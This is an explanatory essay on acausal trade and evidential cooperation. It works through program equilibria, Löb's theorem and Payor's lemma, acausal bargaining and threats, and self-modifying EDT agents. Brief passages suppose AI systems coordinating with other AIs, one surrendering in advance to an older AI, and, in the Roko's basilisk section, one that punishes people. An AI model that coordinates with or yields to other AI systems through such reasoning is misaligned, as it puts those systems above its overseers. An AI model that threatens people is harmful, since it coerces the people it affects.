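If Ruth will meet Omar after both have decided, he can pay her directly, or see whether she built the tower and treat her accordingly. Even a causalist may then have a reason to build it, because the tower will affect how Omar behaves. Armstrong discusses a story in which a new AI system realizes that it is probably not the first in the universe, estimates how an older one would react to it, and surrenders in advance. He doesn't classify this as acausal, because the new system is preparing for an encounter.

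In fully acausal trade there is no delivery, no reputation and no one to enforce the bargain, so it seems that Ruth should let Omar commit himself and then back out. The usual answer is that a good predictor would have foreseen this, so an agent disposed to back out would never have had a partner. That is reasonable, but it depends entirely on how well Omar can predict someone he has never heard of.

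### Doubtful and unusual partners

The threshold above applies only if Ruth is certain that Omar exists. If he exists with probability *p*, and *c* and *d* now describe what he does if he exists, she should give only if 3*p*(*c* − *d*) exceeds 1. When *p* is 1/2, he must be at least 67 percentage points more likely to give if she gives than if she doesn't. When *p* is below 1/3, she should not give even if he would mirror her perfectly.

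When the parties can choose how much to give, doubt about whether the other exists also makes each give less. Armstrong supposes that an agent gives up almost nothing to provide the first bit of help and more for each further bit, so that after *x* units it gives up value at a rate of *x* per unit. If both parties certainly exist, each provides 1 unit, giving up 1/2 and receiving 1, for a net gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists with probability *q*, each stops at *q* units, because providing more would mean giving up more than the chance of a matching unit is worth. Each gives up *q*²/2 and expects to receive *q*², for an expected net gain of *q*²/2. Halving the probability therefore cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" because a partner is less likely to exist and, if it does exist, provides less.

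Unusual agents also have few trading partners. Armstrong notes in another part of *Acausal Trade* that distant agents have, at best, statistical knowledge of which agents exist. If Ruth is very unusual, none of them knows about her, and she cannot tell them. Her existence is some evidence that people like her are common, but only people like her have that evidence, so it mainly helps her trade with them.

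An unusual agent also has less reason to keep up her side of a trade. Armstrong imagines a population of humans who all want the same things and appoint one person to decide for everybody. By coincidence, she makes decisions in a way unrelated to how other humans make them. Distant agents treat humanity according to what humans are generally like, so she can stop helping them and humanity loses nothing. In terms of the threshold, her *c* and *d* are equal. The humans cannot plan to exploit this, because distant agents could also predict an inclination to appoint such people. Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and their wants are different enough. There might be so many potential partners that some trade happens anyway, but nobody has a good estimate of how many there are or how much they differ.

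### Predicting a predictor

The step where Omar reasons as Ruth does has a problem. Ruth wants to give only if Omar would, so she imagines him deciding. But he wants to give only if she would, so the Omar she imagines is imagining her, that imagined Ruth is imagining him, and so on. If each has to finish simulating the other before choosing, neither ever chooses.

Game theorists have studied a version of this problem in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code. A *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and if either player submits a different program instead,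 the remaining CliqueBot defects. But a single extra space in one copy makes both defect, so CliqueBot cannot help Ruth and Omar.

Simulation can work if something stops the programs from simulating each other forever. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes programs that usually run the opponent's code and respond to the result, but occasionally act without running it. The survey lists them alongside CliqueBot as one of the main families of cooperative programs. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, they go through an average of 20 nested runs before one cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too. A player who switches from giving to not giving lowers the chance of receiving from 100% to 5%. This drop of 95 percentage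 points is well over the threshold of one third, so the player does worse by not giving.

Twenty nested runs are easy for a short program but much harder if each run simulates a civilization. The alternative is to *prove* something about the other party without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as those axioms prove only truths.

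Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though mutual defection also looks consistent. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of φ, and both programs find it.

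Barasz and colleagues also worried that FairBot wastes utility by cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot. The researchers also show that no program acting on proofs of this kind can both cooperate mutually with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it considers how its opponent treats third parties, as PrudentBot's second test does. To find out whether Omar's help is conditional, then, Ruth has to ask both how he would treat her and how he would treat somebody who never gives.

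FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other even though they are different functions, since they treat CooperateBot differently. Each program only needs to be able to reason about the other, so their cooperation does not depend on how similar two algorithms must be to count as the same, a question that caused trouble for FDT.

### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has tried to make such proofs short enough to be practical. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), he gave a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can examine only proofs up to a certain length. In 2023 he turned to a simpler result by James Payor, which takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen using Löb's theorem.

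Let x be the statement that everyone in some group cooperates, and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. Suppose one can prove that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy in this sense. By Payor's lemma, one can then prove that the group cooperates.

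```
1.  x → (□x → x)         true of any statement x
2.  □x → □(□x → x)       from line 1
3.  □(□x → x) → x        the assumption about the group
4.  □x → x               from lines 2 and 3
5.  □(□x → x)            line 4 has just been proved
6.  x                    from lines 3 and 5
```

If the group cooperates, it is trivially trustworthy (line 1), so a proof that it cooperates yields a proof that it is trustworthy (line 2). By assumption, a proof that it is trustworthy is enough to make it cooperate (line 3). A proof that it cooperates is therefore also enough to make it cooperate (line 4), which is what trustworthiness means. Lines 1 to 4 thus prove that the group is trustworthy, so by line 3 it cooperates. Ruth and Omar don't need to work through an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

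Critch's theorem in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies this to three agents, each with its own proof system. Each agent checks that the group is trustworthy before cooperating, and together these checks guarantee that all three cooperate. A commenter on the post describes the idea as cutting a loop. When Alice considers what Bob will conclude about her, she should treat his conclusion as settled by her own choice instead of following his reasoning through another level. Under FDT, an agent should treat a predictor's conclusion about it in much the same way.

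Another reader of the post pointed out that □x → x is also true if no proof of x exists, so an agent who could prove that there was no case for cooperating would have to cooperate. The reader asked why anyone would adopt such a policy. The reply was that the agent can never prove from inside the system that there is no such case, and that the construction may work only because two oddities of provability cancel out. The lemma is still valid, but it is less clear that the proof describes anyone's reasons for cooperating.

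The mathematics of proof-based cooperation is sound, but whether it applies to distant traders is much more doubtful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents results verified by Lean, a proof-checking program. It settles several problems that Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022 and refutes one of their examples. However, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch's cooperating program as "firmly embedded in the world of mathematical knowledge", unlike a rational human, who deals with an external world. Omar has not sent Ruth his source code, so she would have to base any proof about him on guesses, and its conclusion would be only as reliable as those guesses.

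A probabilistic version of the lemma would help here. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* offers one, though its author wasn't yet convinced that the assumptions were reasonable. As of May 2026, the LessWrong entry on *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic generalization as something that might work.

### Too many bargains

Ruth and Omar could make deals other than the one in which both always give. Suppose that Ruth always gives and Omar gives with probability *t*. Ruth then averages 3*t* − 1 and Omar averages 3 − *t*. If *t* is 1/2, she gets 0.5 and he gets 2.5. Both do better than they would without trade, and programs exist that would hold them to this deal. In general, program equilibria can achieve any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on her. Every *t* above 1/3 therefore gives a deal that Ruth prefers to no trade,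 and a matching set of deals favours her.

Ruth and Omar cannot haggle, so each must arrive at the same bargain alone. In this game they could settle on the symmetrical one, but real parties would seldom be in symmetrical positions, and reasonable rules of fairness then lead to different bargains. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. If Ruth insists on at least her share under the Nash solution, and Omar on at least his under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they may get nothing even though both are willing to trade.

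Each agent also has a motive to settle on a tough policy before thinking much about the other, so that the other has to adapt. If both do this, they may lock themselves into a conflict. Yudkowsky proposes making toughness unprofitable. If someone demands $6 of a $10 pot that the responder thinks they should split equally, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. This works well when the size of the pot is known and the fair share is obvious. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, has said that he doesn't know how to turn this approach into a general decision theory.

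### Threats

If Omar can infer that Ruth would reward him, he can also infer that she would punish him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she always carries out her threats, she profits on average only when the probability that he pays is above 1/3, because $1,000 times that probability must exceed $500 times the probability that he refuses. If she can predict that Bob would refuse, she has no reason to threaten him.

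In an acausal threat, Alice cannot deliver the demand to Bob. He has to infer that she exists, that she has a button and that she would press it if he didn't pay. She has to predict that he would make these inferences and then give in.

An agent that wants to trade but ignore threats has to tell the two apart, which is hard to do from the payoffs alone. One option is to compare each with what would have happened by default. A contributor to *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* objects that once bargaining or blackmail has happened, the default is known to be impossible, and suggests that blackmail is not a simple property of the decision problem. But agents who cannot draw the distinction would have to count not blowing up somebody's car as a charitable gift. Another suggestion is to ask which reputation would serve the target best. Ruth does better if others know that she responds to offers,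 because that gets her ocean seeded, while Bob does better if others know that he doesn't respond to threats. This seems to be the right way to draw the distinction, but it requires a theory of how other agents would have acted if the target had been different, and decision theorists disagree about that.

Fear of acausal threats has caused real distress, mostly because of "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment about a future AI system that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reproduces Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that the threat fails. Once the system exists, it cannot change the past, so punishing people would use up resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky admits that this is a causalist's argument, and that the theories on which twins cooperate also challenge it. He therefore adds that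 a system that wanted to influence people would most like to have its threat believed without carrying it out. To rule out that bluff, a person would need very detailed knowledge of how the system decides, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody has.

The second argument is better, and it applies to friendly bargains too. If humans know too little about distant minds to be worth threatening, they probably also know too little to strike a specific deal. One commenter on the post accepts the argument about humans but still worries about what advanced AI systems might do to each other, since they might have the knowledge humans lack.

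### Norms instead of deals

Critch thinks one-to-one deals are the wrong focus. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length his case for an alternative he calls "acausal normalcy". He argues that short arguments take less computation than nested simulations, so distant civilizations would mostly reason about each other in general terms. Tailoring a favour to one hypothetical partner would then be a poor use of effort. A civilization would do better to work out what a great many others would value and provide that, so that all of them have reason to reciprocate. Civilizations could also converge on norms and refuse to deal with those who break them.

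The 1/3 threshold helps explain the second step. Suppose that Ruth can think of a thousand kinds of partner, each with a 0.1% chance of existing. If she builds a tower that only Omar's kind would value, she gives up 1 unit for an expected return of at most 0.003 units. Now suppose that all thousand kinds value the same thing, and that each kind that exists would give 3 units to agents who supply it and nothing to agents who don't. Ruth's expected return from supplying it is 3 units.

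Critch's main candidates for such values concern boundaries, meaning rough causal separations such as cell membranes, skins, fences and national borders. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a better candidate than "follow this season's fashions", because almost any kind of creature will have some boundary it needs to maintain. He adds that moral philosophy is the nearest thing humans have to a search for acausal norms, since it involves asking what reflective beings in general would agree to. He thinks Payor's lemma shows that such reasoning about reasoning needn't be circular.

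One reply is that civilizations might go beyond norms, with each working out its own values and then merging its utility function with everyone else's. Critch answered that merging already requires norms. The parties have to decide, for instance, whether to add or multiply their utilities and how to protect themselves from any party that exaggerates its preferences.

Others doubted the link with human morality, because human moral philosophy is full of the accidents of human life and there may be widely shared norms that nobody on Earth could guess. One reader gave the example of a universe where most civilizations detest logarithmic spirals for some unknown reason. The same reader thought it plausible but far from clear that boundaries would matter so much. The reader was also unconvinced that provability was the right model, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how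 to extend the results much beyond simple games.

As with the unconditional benefactor, if distant civilizations would respect Ruth's boundaries whatever agents like her did, their restraint would be good for her but give her no reason to show restraint herself. Critch's argument requires them to treat agents like her worse if such agents break the norm. But a civilization that has little to fear from others may not bother to make its conduct depend on theirs. Critch also doesn't think the norms are self-enforcing. Humans often ignore them already, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

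## Cooperation with many similar agents in a large universe

Ruth could trade with Omar only if each had worked out how the other would respond to being helped. Cooperation between strangers may require less. If many people in distant galaxies think about such decisions roughly as Ruth does, her choice is evidence about theirs, even if none of them has tried to predict her. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that people in this position should take each other's values into account. Supporters used to call this idea "multiverse-wide superrationality" and now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

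### From correlation to compromise

The argument assumes that the universe is large enough to contain a great many planning creatures that can never exchange a signal. The cosmologists Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk estimated in 2011 that, with 99% probability, the whole universe is at least 251 times larger than the part we can observe. A universe of that size might not be enough, because nobody knows how rare such creatures are, but in some cosmological theories the universe is infinite.

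Some of these creatures must also reason enough like Ruth that her choice is evidence about theirs, and she must accept EDT or another theory on which such evidence counts. She must also care about what happens where they live.

This doesn't yet give Ruth a reason to compromise. If everyone who reasoned like her also wanted oceans full of life, they should all simply seed oceans. But people can reason alike and want different things, and some of those whose choices are correlated with Ruth's want stone towers. If she decides to pursue only her own values, they have probably decided to pursue only theirs, but if she decides to give some weight to the values of everyone who reasons this way, they have probably done the same, and some of them are seeding oceans.

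Ruth gains from this only if a compromise achieves more than everyone going their own way. It often would, because of diminishing returns. A civilization seeds the easy oceans on a planet first and leaves the frozen or acid ones for last. Once only the hard ones remain, it could perhaps build several towers with the resources needed to seed one more ocean. Location matters too, since a civilization with plenty of rock can build towers easily, regardless of who wants them.

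Someone who accepts the argument should therefore look for things that are easy to do where they live and that many others would value. The agents they help need not be the ones who help them, since one agent can benefit a second, the second a third, and the third the first, as Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Ruth should also spend less effort on converting people to her values. Her campaigning would be evidence that people elsewhere were campaigning for theirs, and the campaigns might cancel out, an argument Treutlein reports from Oesterheld's paper.

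### How much correlation is enough

Imagine that 100 agents want oceans and 100 want towers. Each can either make 1 unit of what its own side wants, or compromise and make 0.7 units for each side. (Square-root returns would give roughly these figures. If putting a share *s* of one's effort into a goal yields √*s* units, an even split yields √0.5, or about 0.71, for each goal.)

Let everyone else in Ruth's own group do whatever she does. The group then makes 100 units of ocean life if she refuses to compromise and 70 if she compromises. Let *c* be the probability that the other group compromises if Ruth does, and *d* the probability that it compromises if she doesn't. When the other group compromises, it provides 70 units of what she wants, and otherwise it provides none. Compromising is worth 70 + 70*c* to her and refusing 100 + 70*d*, so she should compromise only if

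c − d > 3/7

which is about 43 percentage points. (The same fraction came up in the twins' dilemma, but that is a coincidence.)

The threshold is high partly because Ruth's own group matches her perfectly. When she compromises, 99 other people who share her values also stop promoting those values full-time. If her choice were weaker evidence about theirs, she would lose less by compromising, and the threshold would be lower. This weakens the objection that no human choice could be strong enough evidence about what aliens do.

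Let *k* be the amount by which her compromising raises the chance that any given member of her own group compromises, and let *e* be the same for any given member of the other group. She gives up 0.3 units herself, and expects 99 others to give up 0.3*k* each. In return she expects 70*e* from the other group. Compromising pays if

70e > 0.3 + 29.7k

If *k* is 1, the threshold is the same as before. If *k* and *e* are equal, they need only exceed 0.0074, so a rise of less than one percentage point is enough. As the groups get larger, Ruth's own 0.3 units matter less, and the condition approaches *e* being more than 3/7 of *k*. Weak correlation is therefore not an obstacle if it is about equally weak on both sides.

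The objection has more force if the two sides differ. In large groups, compromise is still worthwhile if *k* is twice *e*, but not if it is three times *e*. An agent's values and its way of making decisions may shape each other, in which case those who decide as Ruth does will mostly want what she wants. On the other hand, people on Earth who accept the same decision theory often have very different values. Agents in different circumstances may also face the same abstract choice of whether to adopt a policy of compromise. These considerations don't determine the ratio of *k* to *e*, and nobody knows how to measure it.

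Ruth might also be unsure which decision theory is right. Compromising loses her 0.3 units by causalist standards, but gains her 40 by evidentialist standards if both groups would match her choice. If she can compare these units directly, she should compromise whenever she gives evidentialism a probability above about 0.7%. Treutlein cites such arguments as a reason people with little confidence in EDT might still take ECL into account. A causalist can reply that a theory shouldn't get more weight in a decision just because the stakes are higher by its standards.

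### Choosing the compromise

The example allowed only one compromise, and the groups were the same size. If 300 agents wanted oceans and 100 wanted towers, the ocean side would lose 90 units from an even split and gain at most 70. They might accept a different split, but neither side can propose one to the other. Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem, although the agents never bargain.

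In his model, each player is a civilization in its own part of the universe. It has a *type*, which covers its values and circumstances. Players know their own types but not each other's, and they all start from the same probabilities. Treutlein mostly assumes that a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players, which excludes some values, such as wanting the average happiness across the universe to be high. A player of type *t* then expects

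EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here *n* is the number of players, p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *t*′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type *t*′ provides to one of type *t*. The sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is the utility the player provides to itself, which hardly matters when *n* is large, just as Ruth's own 0.3 units hardly mattered.

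In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others' actions stayed the same. In this model, every player would then pursue only its own values. To represent Ruth's reasoning, Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibria*. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which any action a player might take has at least as high an expected utility, *conditional on the player's taking it*, as any alternative. Conditioning on an action with zero probability is undefined, so the definition gives every action some probability and considers what happens as the probabilities of the unused actions shrink to zero.

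In one of Treutlein's examples, a player can compromise by providing 2 units to every player, including itself, or refuse and provide 3 units to every player of its own type and nothing to the rest. Any other player is equally likely to be of either type. If everyone makes the same choice and there are only two players, each can expect 4 units from compromising and 4.5 from refusing, so they refuse. With ten other players, each can expect 22 units from compromising and 18 from refusing.

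Treutlein proves that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as it would if all the players pursued their own values. The proof uses beliefs under which a player who departs from the plan takes this as a sign that the others have gone back to pursuing their own values. So compromise is rational under some consistent beliefs. But the theorem covers every mutually beneficial plan, and the outcome in which nobody compromises is also a dependency equilibrium, so Ruth can't use the theorem to decide which beliefs to hold. If she thinks the players' choices are independent, only the uncooperative outcome remains an equilibrium.

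The players need some other way to single out one compromise. Treutlein shows that, if returns diminish smoothly, they miss some of the possible gains unless they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose that seeding one ocean fewer would let Ruth build two more towers, and would let Omar build four more. If Ruth seeds one more ocean and Omar seeds one fewer, the number of oceans stays the same and there are two more towers. Agents who all maximized the same sum would look from outside like a single agent with one goal, but each would have joined for the sake of its own values.

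Oesterheld suggested choosing the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no compromise at all. In his example, maximizing the rescaled sum requires one player to give up 1 unit, with nothing in return, so that the other can gain 3. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which gives every player some gain. In another example, with square-root returns, three quarters of the players have one set of values and the rest have another. If the solution weights each type by how common it is, every player puts about 85% of its effort into the majority's values and 15% into the minority's. Compared with no compromise, this raises utility by about 23% for the majority and over 50% for the minority.

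Treutlein also thinks that distant agents are likely to arrive at the Nash solution independently, because it follows from a few simple axioms. His searches turned up more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he concedes that this may be partly because Nash is more famous and published first. The paper count is also weak evidence about distant agents because the economists who wrote the papers had read each other's work.

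The Nash solution can also be unstable. Treutlein describes three players who would each get 3 units if they all worked for themselves. The solution gives the third player 5.67 units and the others 4.33 each, even though the third still works only for itself. The first two could get 5 each by compromising only with each other, so they have no clear reason to include the third. Treutlein proves that, when utilities are sums of separate contributions, there is always some outcome that no subgroup would want to leave. But sometimes every such outcome leaves a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated. This can happen when two players benefit a third by accident only until they compromise with each other.

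His model also qualifies the "double decrease" that Armstrong found when partners doubt each other's existence. In his model, the effect of doubt depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. Suppose there are two types and each player thinks the others are equally likely to be of either. With square-root returns, Treutlein's formulas give a gain from compromise of 41%. If each player instead thinks each of the others has only a 1/4 chance of being of the other type, the gain falls to 5%. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the corresponding gains are 93% and 30%.

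### The part of a correlation that an agent can use

Suppose that Ruth gives money to a neighbour out of kindness, and that her gift is good evidence that kind people everywhere are doing the same. She can't use this correlation to pursue her goals, even if it is strong. If she gave the money because of what it would show about people in other galaxies, she would be reasoning in a way that most kind people don't, so her gift would be much weaker evidence about what they do. Supporters of ECL therefore distinguish an agent's total acausal influence from the part that the agent can use to pursue its goals. The usable part extends only to agents who also think about acausal influence and act on their conclusions.

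This restriction needn't change the 3/7 threshold. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 agents in each group think about acausal influence. The other 40 do whatever they would have done anyway, so they don't affect the comparison. If the 60 in Ruth's group match her, she loses 18 units by compromising and gains 42 if the other 60 compromise because she does. The other side's chance of compromising must still rise by 3/7. The restriction does matter when this kind of thinking is more common on one side. If 60 people who want oceans think this way but only 20 who want towers do, Ruth loses 18 units by compromising and gains at most 14. Treutlein similarly finds that, in a large population, doubting whether agents of some type reason in the relevant way has the same effect as thinking that the type is rarer.

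It is harder to say where *c* and *d* come from. The threshold treats them as probabilities that Ruth has before she decides. But, as with Omar, each side's prediction depends on the other's. Treutlein says that forming these beliefs already involves making choices, so an agent can't finish forming them before it starts to choose. For this reason he sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. He does think humans might manage ECL, while trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected the problem with his scepticism about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. The problem is serious for anyone who hopes to apply the threshold, because Ruth's answer might depend on when she stopped thinking.

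### Unknown values and infinite populations

Ruth can't help people who want towers unless she knows that they want towers. Her ignorance is also evidence that they can't help her well, since they presumably know just as little about what she wants. If the other side's attempts to compromise serve her values only with probability *g*, she needs its chance of compromising to rise by 3/(7*g*). This is about 57 percentage points when *g* is 0.75. When *g* is below 3/7, the required rise is more than 100 percentage points, so no correlation is strong enough. She could promote only things that almost any planning creature would value, or commit herself to a compromise now and leave the details until somebody knows more. Treutlein leaves open whether humans can make useful progress on what distant agents value, or whether only superintelligent AI systems could. According to the Center on Long-Term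 Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL, the subject is not currently one of the organization's research priorities.

Some distant agents may want things Ruth hates, and a general compromise would help them too. Refusing to compromise wouldn't necessarily stop this. If their values are exactly opposed to hers, they gain from general compromise whenever she loses from it, so they have no reason to refuse when she does. Her refusal would mainly be evidence that other agents who would lose from compromise also refuse, and she would miss out on any help the others might have given her.

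Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, but he admits that a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. If infinitely many agents want oceans and infinitely many want towers, Ruth's side both loses and gains an infinite amount from a compromise, and the difference is undefined. She could compare averages over larger and larger regions, but the answer may depend on the order in which she adds regions. Anyone who cares about totals across an infinite universe faces this problem, and Treutlein finds it plausible that a general solution would leave his conclusions intact.

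He is more worried that there may be a continuum of agents and value systems. Even in a finite population, it is unclear what happens if there are as many types as players. Each type might then be so rare that what a player does for itself can no longer be ignored in the calculation. Ruth would be back in something like the two-player game, where compromise wasn't worthwhile.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

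If Ruth changed how she makes decisions, the set of people whose choices are correlated with hers would change too. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what sort of agent an EDT agent would turn itself into if it could. He assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice, so all acausal influence comes from similar reasoning.

In his main example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program that decides whether to pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can choose a program that never pays or a "cooperator", which pays if paying would be good news according to its designer's original beliefs. Two cooperators almost certainly act alike. Alice follows EDT and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob deploys a cooperator. She also believes her choice of program is no evidence about which program he deploys or what it will do.

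If Alice deploys a cooperator, it will pay, because it expects about −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 dollars from paying and about nothing from refusing. But Alice deploys the program that never pays, because she expects 10*q* dollars if she deploys it and 10*q* − 1 if she deploys the cooperator, where *q* is the probability that Bob's program pays.

The two calculations differ because the cooperator conditions on its own payment, which is strong evidence about a similar program, while Alice conditions on deploying the cooperator, which gives her no evidence about Bob. So although Alice would cooperate with her own twin, she makes sure that her successor won't cooperate with *its* twin. If Bob does the same, they both get nothing, while two cooperators would have earned them $9 each.

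Alice would choose differently if her choice of program were correlated with Bob's. If deploying a cooperator made it 50 percentage points more likely that Bob's program would pay, she would expect an extra $5 for her $1. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent would want its successor to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when the parent made the change. The successor would do this even if its own choices were no evidence about theirs, and it would ignore its own new correlations. Two successors that reason in the same way could therefore want to help different agents, depending on who made them.

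Finnveden argues from a single case and only suspects that the result generalizes. The result also depends on his assumption about prediction. If Alice and Bob could each see which program the other had deployed, deploying a cooperator would be much better.

A successor of this kind needs to know whom to help. Finnveden's answer is that it should help agents who influence it, even if it doesn't influence them. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others. Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Carol's, and Carol's influences Alice's, in each case raising the probability of the corresponding act by 50 percentage points. There is no influence in the other direction, perhaps because each of them has already learned something about what one of the others did. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit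 Alice. If she sends money to Carol, it is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice. She therefore helps Carol and expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 dollars.

Now suppose each 50% means that influence is equally likely to be complete or absent. Anyone can pay 10 cents to find out which is true of any one link in the circle. Alice can pay Carol without checking anything, or pay her only if a check finds influence. If Alice influences Bob, his policy corresponds to hers.

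| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected gain from Bob | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The second policy does badly because Bob, following the corresponding policy, pays Alice only if he influences Carol, which is unrelated to whether Alice influences him. Under the third, Bob checks whether Alice influences him and finds that she does in exactly the cases where her policy affects his. Alice should therefore buy evidence about who influences her, but she has no use for evidence about whom she influences. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he still finds it puzzling.

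When influence is mutual, the results are closer to common sense. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and that either one's choice to pay makes the other more likely to pay by 50 or 10 percentage points, with equal probability. Paying gains an expected 50 cents in the first case and loses 70 cents in the second. Without further evidence, paying loses 10 cents on average, so neither pays. If both can find out which case they are in and pay only in the first, each expects to gain 25 cents, so the evidence is worth buying if it costs less than that. In general, such agents buy evidence about their correlation if it is cheap enough and could change whether the deal is worthwhile.

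Evidence can also destroy a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of becoming powerful, and both would like an agreement that if only one of them becomes powerful, that person will help the other. Once Alice learns that she is the powerful one, she has nothing to gain from the agreement. Unless she can commit in advance, she and Bob may both do better if she doesn't find out too early.

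A successor must also ignore what its parent chose when it works out who influenced that choice. If Alice's successor treats her choice as known, nothing Carol does can make that choice more or less probable, so Carol seems to have had no influence on it. The same would be true of everyone else, so the successor would help nobody. Finnveden guesses that a successor can safely use any evidence other than the parent's choice and its effects. Such evidence may raise or lower the successor's estimate of Carol's influence, but on average it leaves the estimate unchanged.

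## Is the agent a body or an algorithm?

So far, Ruth and the people who cooperate with her have counted as separate agents, which makes acausal influence look like one agent's influence over another. If Ruth and Vera were one agent, the influence between them would be within a single agent. Whether they are one agent depends on what an agent is. On a *physicalist* account, an agent is a particular physical thing, such as a human body or a computer, so Ruth and Vera are two agents however alike they are. On an *algorithmic* account, an agent is a procedure for making decisions, and it exists wherever something carries it out.

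### Writing on a distant whiteboard

*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an extreme version of the twins' dilemma. The authorities make a perfect copy of an AI system that wants money only for itself. They take the copy so far away that light from one system could not reach the other before they choose. Both systems are deterministic and receive the same inputs, and they are in identical rooms with a whiteboard and markers. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

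Carlsmith thinks taking the thousand would be crazy. If the system wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail, because the copy would try every trick it tried. Carlsmith concludes that the system controls what happens on a whiteboard light-years away. He finds this extremely weird and calls it a kind of magic.

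He also thinks that causal reasoning uses the wrong numbers here. Suppose the system starts out 99% sure that its copy will take the thousand. By the causal formula, sending the money is worth $10,000 and taking the thousand is worth $11,000. But the system knows that if it sends the money, it will receive a million.

In Carlsmith's sense of "control", an agent can control something it can't change. Suppose the authorities make the copy on Monday and both systems choose on Friday. How the program will respond to Friday's inputs is already fixed on Monday, and nothing that happens on Friday can change that. But in a deterministic world the future is just as fixed, and people still decide whether to make a sandwich. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. If the system chooses freely on Friday, then in a sense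 it also chooses what was already true of the program on Monday.

One reader objected that the copy's own state fully explains what it writes, so there is no need to mention the original. Carlsmith could agree, since he says that neither system is the other's puppet and that a message from one to the other is equally a message in the opposite direction. But if the relationship is so symmetrical, "control" seems a strange word for what either has over the other.

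A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raises a logical difficulty. Carlsmith ignores the outcomes in which the two systems choose differently, because they are impossible. But if both systems take the thousand, it was also impossible for both to send the money, since the program is deterministic. If impossible outcomes don't count, only one outcome is left and there is nothing to choose. The obvious reply is that the system knows in advance that the mixed outcomes are impossible, but doesn't yet know which of the two matching outcomes is. That seems enough to justify sending the money, but it is an evidentialist's reason and doesn't require the system to control its copy.

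### Soares on the word "you"

Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, replied to Carlsmith in a set of notes. He thinks the sense of magic comes from assuming that "you" refers to just one body.

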